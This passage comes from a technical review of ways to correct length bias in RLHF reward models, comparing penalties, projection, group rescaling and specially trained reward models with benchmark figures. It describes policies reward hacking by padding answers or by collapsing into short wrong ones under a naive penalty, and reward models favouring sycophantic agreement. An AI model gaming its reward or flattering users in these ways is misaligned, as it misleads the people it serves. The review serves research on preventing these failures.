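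Stack was the exception. Balancing also lowered the reward model's accuracy there, from 70% to 61.9%, but the policy trained on the balanced reward model wrote 148-token answers, shorter than the starting model's, and won 57% of comparisons against ordinary PPO. A reward model can therefore be a better training target despite lower test accuracy, if the lost accuracy came from relying on a shortcut.

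### A fixed charge for length

The simplest correction charges every word, token or character at the same rate:

corrected reward = reward − λ × length

In the invented egg example, the plain answer scored 1.0 and the padded one 1.4. In a second invented example, a user asks how to cook soaked kidney beans in a slow cooker. A safe answer needs 90 words because it has to explain that the beans must boil hard first, since a slow cooker may not get hot enough to destroy a toxin in them. An unsafe answer just says "Put the soaked beans in a slow cooker on low for eight hours."

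| Answer | Words | Reward | Reward after a charge of 0.01 per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg, plain | 17 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Egg, padded | 71 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Beans, safe | 90 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| Beans, unsafe | 13 | 1.30 | 1.17 |

The penalty correctly reverses the ranking of the egg answers, but it does the same to the bean answers, so training would now favour the bean answer that could make someone ill.

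The penalty reverses a ranking whenever the longer answer's reward advantage, divided by its extra words, is less than λ. This ratio is 0.0074 for the padded egg answer and 0.0091 for the safe bean answer, so a penalty of 0.008 per word would rank both pairs correctly. But if the safe bean answer were 120 words long with the same reward, its ratio would fall to 0.0065, below that of the padded egg answer, and no single penalty would rank both pairs correctly. A fixed penalty works only if useful words always add more reward per word than padding does.

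Training can reinforce such reversals. *HMPO* (2026), which describes a method for shortening models' reasoning, warns that a naive length penalty leads to very short, wrong answers, which is still reward hacking because the policy is exploiting the correction.

Measured results for chat models are more favourable, but hard to interpret. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) subtracted 0.001 from the reward for each character in repeated rounds of DPO. The reward model's best and worst answers out of eight became the chosen and rejected ones. Average length fell by 42%, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. However, the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests with an AI judge, fell from 29.1 to 22.1. This drop could mean that Arena-Hard needs its own length correction, as the report suggests, or that the shorter answers had lost useful detail.

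The ambiguity is sharper in *How2Everything* (2026), which trained models to write how-to instructions. Its length reward was highest for answers close in length to a reference answer, about 97 tokens on average. Qwen3-8B wrote 149 tokens and scored 67.0 on the project's benchmark when trained without this reward, compared with 97 tokens and 48.6 with it. The paper attributes the higher score to verbosity, but the shorter answers may also have left out steps that readers needed, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed to the 18-point drop.

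A penalty weight λ that overwhelms one reward model's scores may be too small to matter in another's, because reward models use different ranges. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, applied the same penalty of 0.001 per character to eight reward models and used each to rank chat models. The penalty had almost no effect for one reward model, but for another it lowered the correlation between its ranking and the length-controlled AlpacaEval ranking from 0.89 to 0.72.

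### Subtracting the reward–length curve

Huang and colleagues proposed to estimate the deduction from the reward model's own scores. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

score = true reward + b(length)

They collect many scored answers and fit a smooth curve of reward against length. Their preferred method, locally weighted regression, fits a separate line around each length and gives nearby answers more weight. For any two answers, they then subtract the difference between the curve's values from the difference in score:

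corrected gap = score gap − [curve(length A) − curve(length B)]

Suppose the curve for the invented reward model is at 0.75 for 13 words, 0.80 for 17, 1.30 for 71 and 1.35 for 90. The padded egg answer leads by 0.40, but the typical lead for these lengths is 0.50, so its corrected gap is −0.10 and the plain answer wins. The safe bean answer leads by 0.70 and the typical lead is 0.60, so it still wins by 0.10. Because the curve flattens, the extra words in the bean answer reduce its score less than a fixed penalty per word would.

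The method needs no human labels or retraining, and correcting 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on one processor. It relies on the strong assumption that the lengths of two answers give no clue, on average, to which is truly better. Where longer answers really are better, the subtraction also removes credit for content. Huang and colleagues offer a constant that scales the deduction down in such cases, but choosing it well requires knowing how much of the slope reflects better answers.

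On RewardBench, the correction raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points, compared with 2.18 for the fixed penalty. The largest gain was 9.2 points and the largest loss was about 1. The correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while the fixed penalty reduced it to 0.21. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Huang and colleagues fitted each curve on the benchmark's own answers. Correcting for the number of headings, lists and bold strings instead of length raised accuracy by an average of 1.86 points.

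They also used the corrected scores to train chat models. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five answers, and the best and worst became a pair for DPO. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with the reward models FsfairX and GRM.

| Chat model and reward model | No correction | Fixed charge | Curve subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
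| Llama, FsfairX | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama, GRM | 41.0% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma, GRM | 63.2% | 66.3% | 70.5% |

The fixed penalty provides most of the benefit for Llama but a smaller share for Gemma. With FsfairX, uncorrected training lengthened Gemma's answers from 1,521 to 2,365 characters. Answers were 1,491 characters long with the fixed penalty and 1,798 with the curve-based correction, which scored better.

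Huang and colleagues also ran eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, which helps because a length-controlled win rate can overrate answers that leave things out. DPO lowered the average benchmark score in all four combinations, and both corrections recovered part of the loss. In the worst case, Gemma with GRM, the average fell from 63.7 to 55.3 without correction and to 58.3 with the curve.

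### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Both corrections so far use only the reward model's inputs and outputs. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction made inside the model, before it outputs a score. The model first represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. A final layer, usually a weighted sum, turns h into the score. If the model represents verbosity along one direction in the space of hidden states, a developer can remove that component from h and compute the score from the rest.

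To find the direction, they average the hidden states of many verbose answers, subtract the average for concise answers to the same questions, and scale the result to length one. Calling this direction p, the correction is

h′ = h − α (p · h) p

where p · h measures how far the state extends along p, and α is 1 for complete removal.

In a toy example, the hidden state has two numbers, one for verbosity and one for content, which the final layer weights by 0.1 and 0.5. The padded egg answer has the state (4, 2) and scores 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, while the plain one has (0, 2) and scores 1.0. The projection sets the first number to zero, so both answers score 1.0. If the layer had weighted verbosity by −0.1, the padded answer would have started at 0.6, and the projection would have raised it to 1.0. The projection therefore corrects a bias in either direction, whereas a fixed penalty on length would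 make a bias against length worse. In real hidden states, the verbosity direction can overlap with content, and removing it then removes some information about content too.

Fein and colleagues built their test from GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The test compares the incorrect solution with both the concise and the verbose correct solutions. A reward model without length bias should do equally well on both comparisons.

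The tests covered an older model based on DeBERTa and four newer models, three from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The figures are the share of comparisons in which the correct solution scored higher, before and after projection.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
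| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the classic bias toward longer answers. Its 83.7% accuracy reflects that bias rather than skill, since it cannot distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. After projection, its accuracy is near chance in both columns. The four newer models have the opposite bias, and the Ai2 model is 25 points less accurate when the correct solution is verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for length. Projection shrinks the Ai2 gap to about 6 points but makes little difference to Skywork Llama.

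Some readers would also mark down a 477-word solution to a primary-school problem. The test partly accounts for this because the other answer is wrong, and preferring it is hard to defend as a matter of taste.

Whether the newer models count as biased toward length depends on how bias is measured. On RewardBench 2, all four tend to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, but they give verbose solutions lower scores on GSM8K. Projection cut DeBERTa's correlation from 0.61 to 0.07 but raised the Ai2 model's from 0.37 to 0.44, which would count as more bias if correlation were the only measure.

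#### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Huang and colleagues' method fits a single curve of reward against length to answers from all prompts. Some prompts call for long answers and may also attract high scores for other reasons, in which case the curve rises with length even if longer answers to any one prompt score no higher. Best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so a correction based on this curve can penalize long answers too much.

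Fein and colleagues tested curve subtraction and projection on 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt. Curve subtraction cut the average strength of the pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, it raised the average strength from 0.10 to 0.12 and left the correlation negative for four of the five reward models. Projection reduced the within-prompt average to about 0.04. In length-controlled comparisons against answers picked by the uncorrected reward models, answers picked after projection won 51.1% of the time on average, and those picked after curve subtraction won 49.7%. With the Ai2 model, projection did worse than no correction, winning 46.2% of the time.

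On new GSM8K questions, where correctness is easy to check, the answers selected after projection were right 62.8% of the time, compared with 62.1% without correction and 61.2% with the curve. Nearly all of projection's gain came from DeBERTa. The accuracy of the answers selected by the newer models hardly changed, so their bias against verbosity did little harm in that setting. The experiment also needed a new length direction, which Fein and colleagues built from AlpacaEval answers instead of reusing the one from maths problems.

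The length projection lowered the five models' general accuracy only slightly, from an average of 70.1% on RewardBench 2 to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count any loss under five points as acceptable, which is generous, since five points is also the spread among the benchmark's top five models.

#### Hedges and confidence labels

The method also reduces one form of false confidence, the reward models' preference for answers stated without hedging. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points because they often preferred a wrong answer stated directly. After the researchers projected out the difference between hedged and direct answers, hedging changed each model's accuracy by no more than four points. When the models could identify the correct answer, they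 still preferred the direct version, but by much less. Skywork Llama's rate of choosing it on GSM8K questions, for instance, fell from 100% to 60%.

Removing a bias completely can also remove useful information. Another test ended each answer with a label of low, medium or high confidence, and measured the correlation between the reward model's preferred label and whether it had picked the right answer. Full projection raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama. Half-strength projection left Skywork Llama's correlation unchanged. Skywork Llama's preference among labels evidently contained information about correctness, and full projection removed much of it along with the bias.

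#### What resisted projection

This method did not fix sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The reward models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

Projecting out an "agreement" direction made the reward models less likely to accept users' wrong suggestions in some tests, but also less likely to accept correct ones. On a broad set of reasoning tasks, Skywork Qwen 8B's acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its acceptance of correct suggestions on questions it had got wrong by itself fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. On GSM8K, the Ai2 model's acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and its acceptance of correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

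The cause seems to be that the reward model represents sycophantic and justified agreement similarly. A linear classifier trained to tell them apart did little better than chance for most of the five models. Whether agreement is sycophantic depends on whether the user is right, which a single direction for agreement doesn't capture.

Fein and colleagues also class a preference for particular models' writing styles as resistant to correction. They measured how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in strength, but all five reward models favoured answers typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. The evidence of resistance is weaker for style than for sycophancy, because a linear classifier could partly detect style, and removing one direction brought the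 classifier's accuracy close to chance in four of the five models.

Even when projection works on the feature it targets, the bias may reappear elsewhere. Fein and colleagues cite Lamparth and others, who found that correcting a single feature tends to redirect a bias instead of removing it.

### Rescaling rewards within a group

GRPO already compares each answer with others to the same prompt, so a length correction can do the same, and NVIDIA used this approach for a released model. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), responses grew quickly during preference training, but mostly in the model's private reasoning, which was not part of the reward model's input. The report therefore distinguishes this growth from reward hacking. To counter it, NVIDIA adjusted each reward by how short the response was relative to its group, with the adjustments summing to zero. Extra bonuses for brevity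 went only to responses that scored high for their group.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply where earlier methods add. In their method, GR³ (group relative reward rescaling), an answer of length ℓ in a group with average length ℓ̄ receives

corrected reward = R × 1 / (1 + α ℓ/ℓ̄)

For chat training, the reward R is the logistic function of the gap between the answer's score and a reference answer's score, so it lies between 0 and 1. Under an additive length penalty, a policy gains as much by shortening a worthless answer as by shortening a good one. Under GR³, the gain from shortening is proportional to R, so shortening a worthless answer gains almost nothing. In the GR³ maths experiments, every additive penalty tested led to a rapid drop in length and a collapse in performance.

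Multiplication still requires tuning. If the egg and bean answers are given a reference score of 1.0 and each pair is treated as a group, GR³ ranks both pairs correctly only when α is between about 0.17 and 0.19. Above that range, the unsafe bean answer ranks higher because its reward is mediocre, not close to zero. Below it, the padded egg answer ranks higher.

Li and colleagues choose α so that an answer with the group's highest reward and average length still scores at least the group's average after rescaling. They take the largest α that satisfies this in nearly every group (at least 99.9%, for example). They used 0.33 for maths and 0.00133 for chat. At the chat value, an answer three times as long as another loses only about 0.1% of its reward relative to the shorter one.

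Even so, the effect on Qwen3 8B was large. The Arena-Hard scores below are not corrected for length, while the AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Model | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2% | 778 |
| Plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5% | 1,670 |
| GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8% | 765 |

Such a small α probably suffices because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Once most answers clearly beat the reference, their rewards cluster just below 1. If they differ by only a few ten-thousandths, a length factor that varies by a thousandth determines which answers count as above average, and the division magnifies its effect. This would also fit the way answers first grew longer during training and then shrank as performance levelled off.

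The Arena-Hard result is more convincing because it has no length correction, so any judge bias toward longer answers would have helped plain GRPO. But both benchmarks use AI judges, so a higher score could not show whether flattery or formatting had replaced length as the exploit.

The reward model in these runs was Skywork Llama 8B, one of the models that gave lower scores to verbose maths solutions in Fein and colleagues' test. Plain GRPO on chat prompts still doubled the length of the answers. Fein and colleagues had found a within-prompt correlation of 0.13 between this model's scores and answer length on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.02 on GSM8K. A developer who tested the model only on maths problems might have concluded that it needed no protection against long answers.

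#### A stricter test of GR³

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, found that length control reduced the quality gain from training, a loss that the original results do not show. They trained Qwen3 4B and GLM-4.7-Flash on 13,000 open-ended prompts, with and without length control. With GR³ set to shorten responses by about a third, Qwen3 4B kept 75.5% of the quality gain from training without length control, and GLM-4.7-Flash kept 70.2%. NVIDIA's method did about as well, at 74.9% and 68.3%.

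Their explanation concerns each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group average. Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose a group has two answers, with rewards of 0.82 and 0.78, and the better one is 50% longer. With α = 0.3, GR³ lowers these rewards to 0.60 and 0.63, so training discourages the better answer. On stored training data, the sign reversed for 11.7% of answers when rewards were finely graded, but for only 0.3% when Weng and colleagues converted the same rewards to pass or fail. Graded rewards are usual in chat training, where a group's answers often differ only slightly in quality.

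Weng and colleagues' setup differed from the original chat runs in three ways. They used an α of 0.3, over 200 times the original value, did not divide by the standard deviation in training, and counted reasoning tokens as part of the length. The original runs used Qwen3 with its reasoning mode switched off. Their finding therefore applies to GR³ at a strength that cuts length by a third, and does not overturn the result for Qwen3 8B.

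One method computes the advantage from quality alone, then adds a bonus only to answers that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average positive-advantage answer. The bonus shrinks when the positive-advantage answers differ clearly in quality. At about 32% compression, the method kept 102.0% of the quality gain for Qwen and 98.4% for GLM.

Preserving the sign explains only part of that advantage. When Weng and colleagues corrected only the reversed signs in GR³, Qwen kept 80% to 87% of the gain. A fixed-bonus version of their method, which also never reverses a sign, kept 82%.

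These percentages refer to an average over three benchmarks, and GLM's score dropped on one of them. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, GLM fell from 53.0 to 40.1 after training on the reward model with no length control, and to 39.0 with the new method. Correcting for length does not fix the reward model's other faults.

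## Reward models trained to separate length from content

Most of the corrections so far start with a finished reward model that mixes length with quality. Developers who train their own reward model can try to keep length out of the score from the start. Some methods give length a separate part of the reward model and discard that part before training the chat model. Others change the training comparisons so that length no longer predicts the winner. A newer approach counts length only for prompts that call for a longer answer.

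### Giving length its own part of the model

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models together and kept only one. The main expert was a 7-billion-parameter model that read the answers normally. The bias expert had 560 million parameters and a higher learning rate, and the researchers added random noise to its input, which blurs the meaning of a text but leaves its length intact. Training multiplies the two outputs, a technique known as a product of experts:

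combined reward ∝ main expert × bias expert

It then fits the combined reward to the annotators' choices with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the two experts' score gaps add. In the egg example, the annotators' 60 to 40 split requires a total gap of 0.405. If the bias expert supplies all of it, training doesn't push the main expert to score the padded answer higher.

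The loss doesn't enforce that division. The fit is just as good if the main expert supplies 0.3 and the bias expert 0.105, so the method relies on the small, noisy model learning length first. It worked only partly. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for a reward model based on BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for one based on LLaMA. PPO with an ordinary reward model lengthened one chat model's answers by 34%, compared with 14% when the main expert gave the rewards. In a small human evaluation, the policy trained with the main expert had a 57.5% win rate over ordinary PPO, counting ties as half.

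Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, replaced the second model with a second output. Their reward model computes two scores from the same hidden state, each as a weighted sum: q for quality and v for length. Three losses shape them:

- ranking loss = −log σ[(q + v) for the chosen answer − (q + v) for the rejected answer]
- length loss = |ρ(q, length)| − ρ(v, length)
- orthogonality loss = |w_q · w_v|

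Here σ is the logistic function, ρ is the Pearson correlation across a training batch, and w_q and w_v are the weights that produce the scores q and v. The ranking loss trains the sum of the two scores to predict the annotators' choices. The length loss trains v to correlate with length and q not to, and the orthogonality loss makes the two scores depend on different directions in the hidden state. Setting w_q to zero would trivially satisfy the last two losses, so the researchers hold the size of the weights fixed. After training, they discard v and train the chat model on q alone.

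The reward model was trained from Vicuna 7B on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written and rated by volunteers. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

Considerable length bias remains despite that near-zero correlation. When people had preferred the longer answer, ODIN also scored it higher 82.4% of the time, compared with 86.8% for an ordinary reward model. When they had preferred the shorter answer, ODIN scored it higher 45.4% of the time, which is better than the ordinary model's 39.3% but still worse than chance. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, which implies that ODIN favored the longer answer in about 73% of pairs and the ordinary model in about 78%. As with curve subtraction, the correlation pooled across prompts can be near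 zero while a bias remains within prompts.

A correlation can also miss a relation that rises and then falls. Suppose answers of 50, 150 and 250 tokens score 0, 1 and 0. The Pearson correlation between length and score is zero, yet best-of-N selection among them would always pick the 150-token answer.

### Learning the shape of the bias

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) observed something like this in practice in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. When ODIN selected the best of eight answers, its selections shifted mainly towards medium lengths, not short ones. Their own method, FiMi-RM, learns how reward depends on length before trying to remove the dependence.

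It starts by training an ordinary reward model. A tiny network of about 6,400 parameters then receives only an answer's length and learns to produce a number that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. In the last stage, the reward model trains on

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + |ρ(reward, the small network's prediction)|

and the two networks take turns every eight steps, so that the small one can find whatever dependence on length remains. In the example with three lengths, it could learn the peak at 150 tokens, and the penalty would then be 1 instead of 0. For the real reward model, the fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped.

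Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on 30,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They used each model to select the best of eight answers or to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval against the starting chat model.

| Chat model and method | Ordinary reward model | ODIN | FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, best of eight | 68.3% | 71.4% | 72.6% |
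| Gemma 2 9B, best of eight | 62.9% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | 58.6% | 58.9% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, DPO | 57.4% | 58.0% | 59.5% |

ODIN improved on the ordinary reward model in every row, but by less than one point in three of them. FiMi-RM outperformed ODIN in every row. Its largest gain came with GRPO on Qwen, where the win rate rose from 58.8% to 67.4% and the average answer shrank from 1,285 to 999 characters. The policies trained with DPO also scored higher on two tests of conversation and instruction following, which makes it less likely that the gains come only from AlpacaEval's length correction.

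The curve itself probably accounts for little of the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line, the best-of-eight win rate for Qwen was 71.7%, less than a percentage point below the full method. With a polynomial, the win rate was 67.1%, lower than with no correction.

FiMi-RM barely changed Qwen's overall accuracy on held-out comparisons (70.1% to 69.8%). But accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% where people had preferred the longer answer and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% where they had preferred the shorter one. FiMi-RM therefore picked the longer answer in about 57% of pairs, close to the annotators' 58%. On Gemma it picked the longer answer in 54% of pairs, slightly less often than the annotators did.

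### Why tests of ODIN disagree

Chen, Zhu and colleagues originally tested ODIN by comparing policies whose answers had equal average length. They trained many policies with different settings and used GPT-4 to compare their answers to 300 open-ended prompts with those of the starting model. For each average length, they took the best score that any setting reached. From about 210 tokens upwards, ODIN's best policies always beat those trained on the ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary ones had a larger search over settings and extra measures such as a length penalty. Eight students also compared answers from policies with similar average lengths, at three different lengths, and preferred ODIN's each time, by a margin that grew with length.

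Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) reported a less favourable result in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. They trained their own version of ODIN on WebGPT and used GPT-4o to compare policies at the same training step. The ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons against the policy trained with an ordinary reward model, lost 31% and tied the rest.

These findings are compatible because the comparisons differ. In the test by Bu and colleagues, the ODIN policy's answers averaged 206 tokens and the ordinary policy's averaged 261. A policy that nearly matches another with a fifth fewer tokens could well win at equal length. The judge may also have favoured longer answers, as AI judges often do. In any case, the difference between 28% and 31% is smaller than the margin of error, which would be about five points even with 1,000 prompts.

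On prompts where people had preferred the longer of the dataset's two answers, the ODIN policy won 26% of comparisons and lost 40%. On prompts where they had preferred the shorter one, it won 30% and lost 22%. Shortening the answers seems to have made them worse on prompts where length had helped, and a comparison at equal length would not show this.

The implementations also corrected by very different amounts. The accuracies in each paper imply how often each reward model picked the longer answer:

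| Test | People | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ODIN, OpenAssistant | 66% | 78% | 73% |
| Bu and colleagues, WebGPT | 59% | 74% | 48% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen on HH-RLHF | 58% | 65% | 63% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemma on HH-RLHF | 58% | 69% | 63% |

ODIN favoured length more than people did in three of these tests and less on WebGPT. The same design can therefore correct too little on one dataset and too much on another, even though the correlation with length was close to zero in both the original test and the WebGPT test.

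### Changing the training comparisons

Another approach keeps the reward model's structure and changes its training data. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. Bu and colleagues repeated the test on WebGPT with another base model and also got poor results. The policy trained on the balanced reward model wrote 125 tokens on average, against 198 for the starting model, and it won 25% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 45%.

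Adding comparisons avoids discarding data. The table gives an invented example of each kind of added pair. Every pair answers the question of how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and the chosen answer is always the plain one: "Ten to twelve minutes in boiling water. Then cool it in cold water to stop the cooking."

| What the edit does | Rejected answer |
|---|---|
| Takes an answer from another prompt | The safe 90-word answer about kidney beans |
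| Worsens one aspect of quality | "Ten to twelve minutes in boiling water." |
| Changes the content and keeps the length | "Four to five minutes in boiling water. Then cool it in cold water to stop the cooking." |
| Keeps the content and changes the length | "Boil the egg for about ten minutes until it is firm", cut down from a long answer that annotators had preferred |

#### Answers from other prompts

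*RRM* (2024) uses the first kind of edit to separate signals that depend on the prompt from artefacts that raise the score whatever the prompt is. According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which found the approach effective, RRM adds comparisons between answers to a prompt and random answers to other prompts. The bean answer loses here but wins when the question is about beans. With enough such pairs, long answers lose as often as they win, so length doesn't help predict the winner.

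RRM improved the reward model's accuracy and the policies trained on it. However, telling an answer about eggs from one about beans takes little judgment. None of the added pairs compares a padded answer with a plain one on the same topic, which is the comparison that matters during best-of-N selection or GRPO. The original comparisons, in which longer answers tend to win, also stay in the data. *RRM* proposes matching the artefacts of the two answers in future work, which would make the added pairs harder to judge.

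#### Edits to aspects of quality

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) presents CROME, which trains a reward model to respond only to the attributes that make an answer good. For the egg question, one such attribute is whether the answer covers cooling the egg. The better answer in the invented pair is also the longer one, so this kind of edit protects useful detail that a pure length correction might penalise.

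CROME ranked answers more accurately than RRM on RewardBench and was more robust to changes in the test answers that preserved their meaning. The researchers also had reward models choose among N answers from Gemma 2 9B to each of 2,985 prompts. GPT-4 preferred CROME's choices to RRM's and an ordinary reward model's at every N tested. Style also affects GPT-4's judgments, so the accuracy results are better evidence that CROME judges content more reliably.

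#### Edits to length and content separately

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) built counterfactual pairs that varied length and content separately. They took 50,000 comparisons in which the longer answer had won and asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the answers. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler. Others changed the content but kept roughly the same length, for example by substituting facts. A classifier then checked whether each rewrite had kept or changed the meaning as intended.

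To decide which comparisons to correct, they checked whether a reference reward model changed its preference when only the length changed. If it did so for more than half of the rewrites, they counted the original preference as length bias. This happened in 47% of cases. The final dataset contained 412,286 pairs, on which they trained with a margin loss:

loss = max(0, 0.5 − score of chosen answer + score of rejected answer)

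The loss reaches zero once the chosen answer leads by 0.5, so training stops widening the gap at that point.

Some of the new labels are doubtful. Suppose annotators preferred a long answer A to a short answer B. The method shortens A to the length of B, and if the reference model now ranks B higher, the method labels B the winner without a person judging the new pair. But annotators may have chosen A for its content, and the new label may be wrong because the shortening damaged that content or because the reference model misranked the pair. The method also always labels edits that keep length fixed as worse than the original, although they include elaboration, which can improve an answer.

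The trained policies still scored well on AlpacaEval against Llama 2 7B Chat. The starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 17.0%, and PPO with an ordinary reward model raised it to 19.0%. The two policies trained with the new reward models reached 36.1% and 37.2% with answers about half as long. Their raw win rates were also higher, at 30.7% and 32.6% compared with 28.5% for ordinary PPO, so the gain does not come only from the length correction.

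Better judgment of content probably does not explain that gain. On the first RewardBench, where guessing gives about 50%, all the reward models in the study scored between 48.6% and 50.6%. On RewardBench 2, where guessing gives about 25%, they scored between 21.9% and 28.8%. Kim and colleagues also tested Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The ordinary reward model matched people's preference in 24.9% of cases, and the two corrected models in 49.3% and 50.8%. The corrections removed the preference for length, but the corrected models still did about as well as guessing. Shorter answers may explain some of the policies' success.

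In the same study, ODIN had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, lower than the starting model's. This is weak evidence against ODIN, because the reward model was not the only difference between the policies. The appendices to the longer version of the study, *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025), show that the ODIN policy used different PPO software and training settings from the others.

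### Keeping length where the prompt calls for it

All of these methods assume that a reward model can score quality without using length. Kim and colleagues explicitly state the underlying assumption that an answer splits approximately into content and length, and that an editor can change either one alone. This is true of the egg answers but not the bean answers, because the safe bean answer needs its extra words to explain the boiling step.

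A loss that penalises correlation with length can also penalise accurate quality scores. Suppose a batch contains the plain egg answer (17 words, true quality 1), the padded egg answer (71 words, quality 1), the unsafe bean answer (13 words, quality 0) and the safe bean answer (90 words, quality 2). Perfect quality scores would have a correlation of 0.81 with length in this batch, so ODIN's length loss would penalise them. To reduce the penalty, the model has to score the safe bean answer or the padded egg answer too low, or the unsafe bean answer too high.

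Fein and colleagues avoid the conflict by requiring only that length not affect the reward when responses are equally correct, but this sets no target for prompts where the extra words make a response better.

Bu and colleagues let the prompt decide. Their method, ALBM, keeps ODIN's two scores and adds a third output that reads only the prompt:

reward = q + p(prompt) × v

Length has no effect on the reward when p is near zero, but a longer answer gets a higher reward when p is positive. The training loss combines a ranking loss on the total reward, separate ranking losses for q and v, and ODIN's length and orthogonality losses. Unlike ODIN, ALBM keeps v while training the chat model.

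The table shows how often each reward model disagreed with people on WebGPT, using Vicuna 7B.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors where people preferred the longer answer | Errors where people preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing and ODIN fixed many errors in the last column but created about as many in the column before it, which covers more comparisons. ALBM created fewer errors there. Its policy wrote 228 tokens on average, between ODIN's 206 and the ordinary policy's 261, and it won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%. It won more often than it lost both where people had preferred longer answers and where they had preferred shorter ones.

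ALBM was more accurate than an ordinary reward model on a subset of HH-RLHF (65.1% against 63.4%), but slightly less accurate on Stack Exchange questions and when Bu and colleagues changed the base model to Llama 3 8B or Vicuna 13B. It beat balancing and ODIN in all of these tests.

#### Which prompts need length

Bu and colleagues describe two kinds of prompt. People want detail in response to a length-sensitive prompt, such as a request for an open-ended explanation, and a direct answer to a length-neutral one, such as why garlic tastes spicy. In the experiments, however, they classify comparisons by outcome, as length-sensitive if people chose the longer answer and length-neutral if people chose the shorter one.

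By this rule, the egg question would be length-sensitive in 60 of 100 comparisons and length-neutral in the other 40, because the label depends on the annotators' choice rather than the prompt. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would be right every time in one group and wrong every time in the other. The table therefore shows that ALBM strikes a better balance overall, but it doesn't show that ALBM has learned which prompts need long answers.

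A separate test on Reddit data addresses that question more directly. The researchers took questions from four forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, and measured how much each reward model's accuracy depended on which of the two answers was longer. They then compared this with how strongly human ratings correlated with length in each forum. ALBM's reliance on length matched the differences between forums more closely than ODIN's or the ordinary reward model's did. It had apparently learned something about where readers prefer longer answers, at least at the level of whole topics.

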